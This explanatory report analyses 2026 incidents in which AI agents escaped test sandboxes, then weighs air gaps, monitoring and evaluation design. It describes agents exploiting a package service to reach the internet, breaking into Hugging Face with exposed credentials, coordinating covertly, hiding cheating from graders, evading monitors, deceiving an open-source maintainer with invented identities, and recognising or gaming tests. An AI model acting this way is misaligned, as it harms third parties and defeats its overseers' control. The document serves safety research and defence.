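Until 2026, the argument for isolation relied mostly on guesses about what agents would do given the chance during a test. There are now detailed records of what some of them did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that its engineers had checked and thought secure. At other companies, somebody had misconfigured the boundary, and the UK's AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Physical disconnection would have helped more in some of these cases than in others.

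### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Staff had switched off the filters that normally stop the company's models from doing dangerous cyber work, to see the models' full abilities. That left only the test environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, a software enclosure that limits which files and programs an agent can reach, and separate network rules blocked direct internet access. The agents could still contact Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and Artifactory could contact the internet to fetch those packages.

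On July 8, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online. The next day, another agent took control of the virtual machine containing its workspace and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. The rules had worked as intended, but they allowed connections to the Artifactory server, which was itself online.

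The agents were looking for answers to the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

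OpenAI had not meant agents in separate runs to communicate, but the agents used Artifactory as a message board, leaving notes in it so that each could start from what the others had found. The hardest tasks seem to have prompted much of this communication. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

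The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in, but OpenAI could not have known beforehand which ones would refuse.

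The company had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training first reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw forbidden internet access around this time, but those in charge of the July response did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | An alarm reported agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
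| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash | Staff found an unauthorised account, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | No alarm led to a response |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | An alarm reported unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents |

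The July 19 alarm came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first had it. Rebuilding Artifactory had kept them offline for less than two days. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did.

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current versions of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for.

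### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Some of the activity may therefore have gone unnoticed for months. Semafor's reporting on Irregular, the outside testing firm, describes similar incidents with Meta's models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) lists Google among the affected companies.

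These tests relied on a network setting to isolate the agent, and the setting was wrong. This is a more ordinary failure than the one at OpenAI. An agent has to be very capable to discover an unknown flaw in a package service, but a much weaker agent can use a connection that somebody left open. Developers can't fix this by patching their software, because the software worked as configured.

A developer that relies on an outside firm to test its model depends on its own settings and on the firm's, which it may find hard to check remotely.

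### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AISI describes 122 runs in which agents, using seven different models, tried to solve a cyber challenge on simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of these machines, so the case was not an escape. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

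Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

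Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was close and avoiding it depended on people being careful.

An alarm on July 28 was triggered by data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, much faster than OpenAI's response, but the first unsanctioned actions had happened about three days earlier. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the test itself had no monitoring. An agent that did the same things without Tor might have continued for longer.

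Agents went out of bounds partly because the instructions in some runs were wrong and led them to believe there was no permitted way to solve the challenge. But agents also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this instruction necessary for models with safety training.

### A wrong setting during training

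OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its systems when, on September 20, a model in training still got out of its isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried and failed to contact search engines directly. It then found a misconfigured DNS resolver and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

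OpenAI's monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically at that point but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue 1,800 in that time.

The consequences seem to have been minor, since the agent only asked a chatbot for help with its task. The incident is still informative because this was the better-defended environment. OpenAI's alarm was far quicker than in July. But one bad setting can open an offline cluster, and the automatic stop meant to limit the damage failed the same day.

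### How the three organisations responded

OpenAI made the largest changes. On July 20 it cut off outbound network access for its test workloads, and it later removed Artifactory from the environment. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also described a new monitoring system in which small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough programs. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they should pause the activity. Monitoring a model this way takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it.

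After the September incident, OpenAI paused its frontier training again and had teams of its own agents attack the environment. It resumed training on October 1 and announced its offline training policy on October 23.

The attacking agents had found many problems to fix, including the weaknesses in the metrics, logging and authentication services. OpenAI said in a public statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. The agents also found that isolated agents on the same hardware could still exchange information, which an air gap around the whole room would not prevent.

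One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The latest release still had the flaw months later. Keeping software up to date therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an agent that can study the code for itself.

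In October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also reported that agents could have used a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its training system is not completely separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. The system is therefore not air-gapped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically disconnecting data centres would add enough security to justify the cost. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, argued that people who ask why the company can't just unplug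 its models misunderstand how training and testing work, but also thought that sandboxing was a solvable problem. In November, OpenAI was still keeping frontier training offline, and said the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

AISI drew three lessons from its own case. It is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks and will require staff to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. The third lesson is that test designers should assume a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and should check that each task has a permitted solution. On October 1, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

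Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. None of the three organisations is known to have air-gapped its frontier tests.

### What an air gap would have prevented

In every case, the agents reached the outside through a network connection. An air gap would have removed it, though some of the trouble would have remained:

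| Case | What an air gap would have prevented | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Access to Hugging Face and every other outside system | Agents exchange messages, take over the package service and interfere with one another's tests |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google | The breaches of outside organisations | Other mistakes in the set-up make the results unreliable |
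| AISI | All contact with real people and projects | Agents attempt similar deception against simulated targets |
| OpenAI, September 20 | The questions to the chatbot | The agent keeps looking for another way to get the answer |

The misconfigured tests are the simplest argument for an air gap, because a wrong setting can't connect a computer to the internet if there is no cable or radio link.

The Hugging Face case adds a less obvious reason. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran OpenAI's test environments, which gave them control of some of the settings meant to contain them. They created new connections that may have exposed part of the cluster to internet traffic. An agent with enough access can change the network settings that keep a cluster offline, but it cannot install a missing cable by running a command.

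Much of what the agents did in July would have been possible even in a sealed room, because a test room also needs something like Artifactory, such as the library computer that hands out saved packages. If all the agents shared one library, they could leave notes in it, as they did at OpenAI, and leave things behind for later tests. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Giving each run its own library and erasing it afterwards would deal with both problems, which an air gap does not address.

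An air gap would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had put up with the inconvenience, and it might not have. Artifactory had an internet connection because the agents needed software and it was convenient to fetch it automatically. In an air-gapped room, the same need would have produced a steady stream of requests to bring in files by hand, and staff under pressure might have been tempted to connect a cable. Babcock and colleagues had warned about this sort of shortcut.

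Some of the connections that OpenAI kept would be easier to replace. Metrics and logs could leave through an outward data diode, and a login server inside the room could replace the outside authentication service. These two changes would remove the two-way links in which the attacking agents found weaknesses.

### Whether faster monitoring would have been enough

A developer might argue that the problem in July was slow detection, and that good monitoring would be cheaper than disconnecting anything. The dates partly support this. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 and first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of July 11. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and expects a serious case to be paused within another 30. If this process had worked in July, it would have stopped the agents more than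 three days before they ran that command.

But the same plan can fail. In September, the alarm came quickly, but the run continued for over two hours. METR and Redwood's finding is more worrying, because monitors can't raise an alarm about actions they never see. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had also tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic graders. OpenAI found that these attempts didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors used, but a more capable agent might succeed.

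Monitoring and disconnection also protect against different things. Monitoring works only if it detects a problem and a person or program then acts, whereas an air gap works even if staff are slow, mistaken or unaware of the problem. But an air gap would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were cheating. The company would have needed to read the logs to find that out, and it would have wanted to know, because scores obtained by cheating are useless as a measure of ability.

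Another easy measure is to keep a model's ordinary safeguards switched on. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This doesn't help much with the tests that matter most here, because a developer who wants to know the limit of a model's abilities switches off some of those safeguards on purpose. The remaining barriers then have to be stronger than in normal use.

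### Why the incidents say little about shielding

None of these incidents is reported to have involved radio. The agents used network connections, which would have worked equally well from inside a shielded room. If OpenAI had put its test servers behind 100 dB of shielding but left Artifactory connected, the break-in at Hugging Face would still have happened.

This doesn't show that a shield is useless, because an agent with a working route to the internet has no reason to look for a radio. If it doesn't use one, that is weak evidence about what it would do without a network. Developers may learn more about whether agents look for Wi-Fi chips left in by mistake if they start disconnecting their test computers from the network.

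The better reason for a shield is to stop outsiders from eavesdropping on the equipment. The incidents didn't test this, because they all began with an agent reaching outwards. The victims wouldn't have noticed an eavesdropper either, since recording a computer's electromagnetic emissions from the next building leaves no trace in its logs. A developer deciding whether to pay for shielding should therefore rely on the laboratory research and the history of espionage, and give these incidents almost no weight.

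### Disclosed failures and failure rates

The incidents show that software boundaries can fail, but not how often. Nobody announces a test that ends uneventfully, so counting the public cases can make failure look more common than it is. The count also leaves out any breaches that went unnoticed or that companies kept quiet about, which would make failure look less common.

The number of famous cases is a poor guide to how many organisations were affected. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only a few of these cases are well known, such as those involving Hugging Face and an Australian government website. One run can affect several organisations, so there may have been fewer than 100 separate escapes.

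AISI's case is unusual because it published the number of runs that went well. The breakdown by model follows from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are alarmingly high, at least for Mythos 5, but they come from a particular challenge with open internet access and the cyber filters switched off. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have caused others. The remaining models had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

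The earlier calculation of when isolation is worth its cost uses p, the probability that a system causes serious harm outside its test. The table is the closest thing to a published estimate of p, but it overestimates p for AISI's own tests because most of the 19 actions were minor and none is known to have hurt anyone. OpenAI's July tests did cause serious harm, but the company has not published a comparable count of ordinary runs that ended safely.

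There is even less evidence about air-gapped tests. None appears among the failures of 2026, but this is weak evidence that air gaps work, because as far as outsiders can tell, hardly any developers were testing frontier agents behind them. The case for disconnection therefore depends on how the agents got out, which the records show quite clearly, and very little on how many times they did.

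## What a test loses when it is cut off

An air gap would have kept the agents of 2026 away from other people's systems, but it would also have changed what their tests measured. Some tasks make little sense without a network, and an agent may behave differently in an obvious test. A locked room also keeps people out, including the outside evaluators who could make the results credible.

### Which tests need a network

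A test of knowledge or mathematics needs no connection. A thousand questions fit in a few megabytes, and a program in the room can compare the answers with a key. If another model grades the answers, as often happens with essays and proofs, that model has to be in the room too. Most coding tests also work offline if staff have saved every package the code needs. OpenAI's claim that most evaluation can do without the live internet is plausible for tests like these.

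Other tests lose more:

| Test | What it needs from a network | Offline substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and mathematics | Nothing | None needed | Nothing |
| Coding | Packages and documentation | Saved copies | Anything nobody thought to save |
| Browsing | Web pages and a search engine | A stored web | Recent pages, and pages that respond to the visitor |
| Live services, such as email or booking | Accounts on working sites | Simulated sites | Other users, and the faults of real services |
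| Cyberattacks | Targets, public information and an attacker's usual tools | A simulated network | Real defenders, and resources the designers didn't think of |

The last row has caused the most disagreement. Security firms have kept their sandboxes off the internet for a generation, but Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes specialists who now want to connect some of them. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that to measure a model's abilities, testers have to get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He has a stake in how people see online testing, because Irregular's own misconfigured tests let models onto the internet, but he is right that an offline test can underestimate an attacker.

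During the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent hid a small program in a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from elsewhere and displayed it on the page, and the agent read the data from the returned image. Few designers of a simulated internet would have thought to include a screenshot service, and without one, an agent could not have shown that it was capable of this.

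An offline cyber test gives a lower limit on what a model can do. If the model succeeds, the developer knows it is dangerous, but a model that fails might have succeeded with access to the rest of the internet.

### Replacing the live web

The obvious substitute for the live web is a collection of saved pages with its own search engine. OpenAI uses one for training and says, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, that models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there. The company needs one because many of its recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which Engadget explains browse the web and operate apps for users.

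Storage is not the main difficulty. If a page takes up 2.5 megabytes with its images, ten million pages need 25 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. At one gigabyte a second, staff could copy the pages into the room in about seven hours.

Saving the right pages is harder. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, reports that some major news outlets block the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, so that AI developers can't train on their articles. A developer can save pages itself, but may run into similar blocks. The gaps are then concentrated in particular kinds of material, such as recent news, and a browsing test that relies on this material will be misleading.

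A small collection can also make a test too easy. If staff save 10,000 pages because they are relevant to the tasks, the agent no longer has to find the useful ones among billions of others. Adding millions of irrelevant pages makes the search more realistic.

A saved page can't do anything that depends on a server. An agent can read a saved shop page, but it can't place an order unless somebody builds a working copy of the shop. People, such as the maintainer who refused an agent's code in AISI's tests, are even harder to simulate. In a closed room, a second model would have to play that part, and it might give in more easily or less easily than a person would.

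Stored pages have some advantages. Every run uses the same stored web, so staff can compare one model's results in March with another's in June. They can also leave out published answers to the test. Some real use now relies on stored pages too. Search Engine Roundtable quotes an OpenAI help page about an offline search setting for ChatGPT, which uses saved pages instead of a live search for each request. TechCrunch noted that nobody yet knows how well training on a stored web compares with training on the real one, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*.

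A stored web must also serve only pages saved in advance, because a cache that can fetch new ones is a filtered network. In May 2026, OpenAI's training environment had a service named WebCache that gave some agents controlled access to live internet content. On May 26, agents used it to request a file from Hugging Face, and 14 minutes later they were writing files there with account credentials that other people had exposed by mistake. Within another 50 minutes, they had set up a relay on Hugging Face and sent a Google search through it. In an air-gapped room, the library computer can serve only what is already on its disks, so agents can't turn it into a relay.

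### The blocked tasks of May 2026

An incomplete offline environment can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. OpenAI traced some of the events before the July break-in to ordinary tasks that had become impossible.

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet whose instructions linked to several files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent attacked Artifactory, the package service, because it was one of the few tools it could reach. The agent tried to make the service fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

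Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. On May 13, a third agent needed the same file and had web access through WebCache. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there, using somebody else's exposed credentials. Other agents began to find the notes that day and added their own, and this started the message board.

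These agents started out trying to finish office and laboratory work, not to escape, and the missing files gave them a reason to look for another way to do it. OpenAI found that models involved in the July incident probed their surroundings most when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or faulty, as the search tool was in September.

Training made the problem worse. In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself the same control, and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the July break-in.

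A test in a sealed room usually doesn't reward the model in this way, but the model may already have the habit. Persistence also matters. OpenAI has described a new model that often kept trying when it hit the limits of its environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In the July tests, agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. Giving an agent less time would reduce the probing, but it would also hide some of the ability that the developer often wants to measure.

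Preparing a large test without gaps is difficult. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks depends on five outside files, and staff have saved 99% of the files. Each task has about a 95% chance of having all five, so about 49 tasks are impossible. Staff can find these by running a known solution to every task inside the room before the test. That doesn't work for tasks nobody has solved, like some in ExploitGym, so the agent should also be able to report that something is missing and move on. The report should not count as a failure, or the agent still has a reason to look for another way to get what is missing. Some agents might then give up on tasks that were only difficult, but staff can check their reports against the list of saved files.

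### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model writes this recognition in its reasoning, and sometimes the only evidence is in its internal calculations. Developers want to know how a model will behave in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

The newest measurements come from a study that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models behaved in a test of whether a model respects warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Depending on the model, the models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

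All six models did worse in the test than in use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about what the test measured mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for such instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

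To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigating system examine a model's internal calculations during a behavioural test. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, the score passed this threshold in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%, according to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct the test results for awareness without that estimate.

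Test awareness is also spreading to models from other developers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within months.

Models mention being tested much less often in some tests than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely did so in its environments, but treats this as a lower limit on how often they recognised a test, since a model can recognise one without writing so.

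### Whether a sealed room makes a model behave better

A model can't detect the metal walls, so the shield should have no effect on its behaviour. But it may notice that web pages stop at a certain date, that a simulated shop has no other customers, or that every outside address fails to respond. An offline cluster without a shield gives the same clues. OpenAI says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look deliberate, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae adds that even a simulation that uses real conversations can look artificial if its tools give inconsistent replies.

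A missing internet connection is a weaker clue that the agent is being tested than a badly simulated one, because some real systems also run offline, such as the defence service Gheorghe-Roman described. Staff may do better to tell the agent truthfully that it has no internet access than to build an imitation it could see through.

No known published study compares a model in an air-gapped room with the same model in use. The evidence from other tests is mixed.

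Some evidence suggests that a model behaves better when a test is obvious. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, in which researchers changed how much a model reasoned about being tested. The less it did so, the more covertly it behaved. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a similar effect in Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Peralice used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls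 the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single environment.

OpenAI's six models showed the opposite pattern. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by UK government researchers, also notes that a model may behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. An agent in a sealed room could reasonably conclude that nothing it attacks is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the size and direction of awareness's effect on behaviour varied between models.

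A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real use and 2% of those it takes for tests. It recognises 80% of tests and wrongly suspects a test in 15% of real use. The rates are then:

rate in the test = 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%

rate in use = 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 10% = 8.8%

The recognition rates fall within the ranges that OpenAI found, but the misbehaviour rates are invented. If the room made the agent recognise every test, the measured rate would fall to 2%, so most of the distortion in this example is already present in the ordinary test. If the agent instead misbehaved more in runs it took for tests, with the 2% and 10% swapped, the ordinary test would measure 8.4% and the true rate in use would be 3.2%.

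A developer can find out how a particular model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested by running the same tasks with and without a line identifying them as a test, as peralice did. If the results differ a lot, the developer should not rely on good behaviour in the room as evidence of good behaviour outside it. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because most models probably try to solve a hard problem whether or not they think it is a test, though a model may deliberately do badly to hide what it can do.

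### What outside evaluators need

Looking inside the model, as Anthropic's method does, would also help, but outsiders rarely get that kind of access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares most external testing today to biology without a microscope, because evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they see just a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access means full access to the model, and there are several levels between the two.

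A locked room makes every level more laborious:

| What the evaluator needs | What it makes possible | What it takes in a locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trying to get past the model's safeguards, or testing it on unfamiliar material | Travel to the room, or sending questions on a drive and waiting for the answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Comparing the model's safety before and after the change | More memory than running the model takes, and checks on the training data |
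| Internal activations (the results of the model's intermediate calculations) | Looking for signs of deception or evaluation awareness | Specialists on site, with analysis software that has passed through staging |
| Weights | Any analysis, including tracing how parts of the model work together | Supervised use on site, with two people approving each operation |

The specialists have to come in person because some data, such as activations, is too large to send out. A large model might produce 16,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every token. At two bytes a number, that is 3.2 MB a token, or 320 GB for a run of 100,000 tokens. Sending this over an outward link of 10 kilobits a second would take about eight years.

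One advantage of the room is that the developer controls what leaves it. This makes possible a level of access that Tlaie and Farrell place just below full access, where evaluators can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. A company that would never send its weights to an outside evaluator might let that evaluator work with them under supervision. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format, though in 2025 they considered it unfeasible.

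Cutting a test off mainly reduces the number of people who can take part. A company can give hundreds of remote testers accounts in a day, while each visitor to the room may need vetting, an escort and a seat. Some of the best testers won't be able to travel or won't pass the vetting. OpenAI reported that staff and outsiders spent more than 5,000 hours testing the biological safeguards for its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models. In a room with four seats and an eight-hour day, 5,000 hours would take 156 working days, or more than seven months.

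### How the UK and US institutes get access

The government institutes work through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what these involved for the two products. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards before release, and versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off some protections so testers could examine the others separately.

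In each round of this work, the institute looked for ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI then strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI judges that ongoing collaboration can be more valuable than a single test before release.

Weekly rounds would be hard to keep up in a locked room. Between rounds, OpenAI would have to bring in the new version of its safeguards, and the institute would have to send its new test programs through staging. If this stretched each round to three weeks, a three-month project would have about four rounds instead of the 13 possible with weekly rounds. The room would suit the most dangerous part of the work, such as testing an unrestricted model, better than repeated checks of a product's safeguards.

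Some of the US institute's testing could not have been done in a shielded room, because it needed the whole product, including the connections to other sites, where the weakness lay. Its testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. They combined two security flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

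Outside evaluators also have to test a model that keeps changing. According to thezvi, METR recently tested an early version of the model that became Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. A slower test makes this problem worse because the developer may have trained a newer version by the time the results are ready.

### Testing without a room

In August 2026, Google announced a way to protect both a model and the test questions without locking either in a room. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial on a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

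The trial addressed an old problem in which either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, who could train the model on them, or the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, who could leak them. The trial ran the model on the questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can issue a cryptographic proof of which program the enclave is running, which both sides can check before they hand anything over. This setup kept the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from Google.

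A shielded room doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the room belongs to the developer, its staff could copy the evaluator's questions from the test computer. If it belongs to the evaluator, the developer has to trust the evaluator with the weights.

The enclave protects secrets but does not contain the model's actions. An agent in an enclave with a network connection could attack other computers, and the encryption might make it harder for staff to see what the agent was doing. The trial ran a model on fixed sets of questions, so the model had little opportunity to do this. Google owned the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so an evaluator still had to trust Google's design and the makers of its chips. The evaluator never saw the weights and so could not study the model's internal workings in the trial, though an enclave could in principle run an analysis program that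 both sides had approved.

An evaluator could combine the two methods by bringing encrypted questions into an air-gapped room and running them in an enclave there. The enclave would keep the questions secret, while the air gap would contain the model. Staff would have to give up reading some of the logs or agree with the evaluator on who may read them.

### Whether the cost is too high

In remarks to Fortune quoted by UNN, Steven Adler objected that if a company air-gapped only its data centres, its research teams would have to work inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere.

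An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI raised a strong objection to air-gapping a training site. The engineer said that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments that models train in. They could hardly all move to Iowa, and those who couldn't work remotely might leave for a competitor.

A test room is far smaller. It can hold one finished model on a server or two, and the developer can build it next to its offices. If two people have to be present day and night and each employee works 35 hours a week, the room needs about ten people, who would cost $3 million a year at $300,000 each. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power alone to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The room would also need equipment and maintenance, but preventing a few such incidents would cover the cost.

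Delaying a release may cost a developer more than the salaries do. If testing in the room delays a release by three weeks, a large developer could lose far more than $3 million in sales, and competitors who skip the test would gain. This is the part of Adler's objection that still applies to a small room. The objection is weaker if other developers take similar steps, and some have. Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. Connected testing also involves delays. OpenAI says that securing its research environments after July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

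The small room is for testing finished models, so it leaves out models still in training, and Adler's objection makes that gap hard to close. The agents that left notes about missing files in May and the one that reached a chatbot in September were all in training, so the room would not have contained any of them.

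## Choosing how much isolation a system needs

A developer rarely has to choose between full isolation and none. There are several levels in between, and the stricter ones cost more. A simple rule is to pick the level with the lowest total:

total = (chance of an attempt × chance that the level fails × damage) + cost

The system makes an attempt when it tries to act outside the test, and the isolation level fails if the attempt succeeds. Isolation also requires equipment, causes delay and prevents the test from measuring some things.

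### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system makes an attempt. The other numbers in the table are invented too.

| Level | Chance of failure | Cost | Total if the damage is $1 billion | Total if the damage is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 30% | $0 | $3 million | $300 million |
| Offline cluster | 3% | $1 million | $1.3 million | $31 million |
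| Air-gapped shielded room | 0.3% | $5 million | $5.03 million | $8 million |

At $1 billion of damage, the offline cluster is the best choice. The room would reduce the expected loss by another $270,000 but costs $4 million more. At $100 billion, the same improvement is worth $27 million, so the room wins easily. The two are equal when:

1% × (3% − 0.3%) × damage = $4 million

This gives damage of about $15 billion. Below about $370 million, even the cluster costs more than it saves, and the sandbox is enough.

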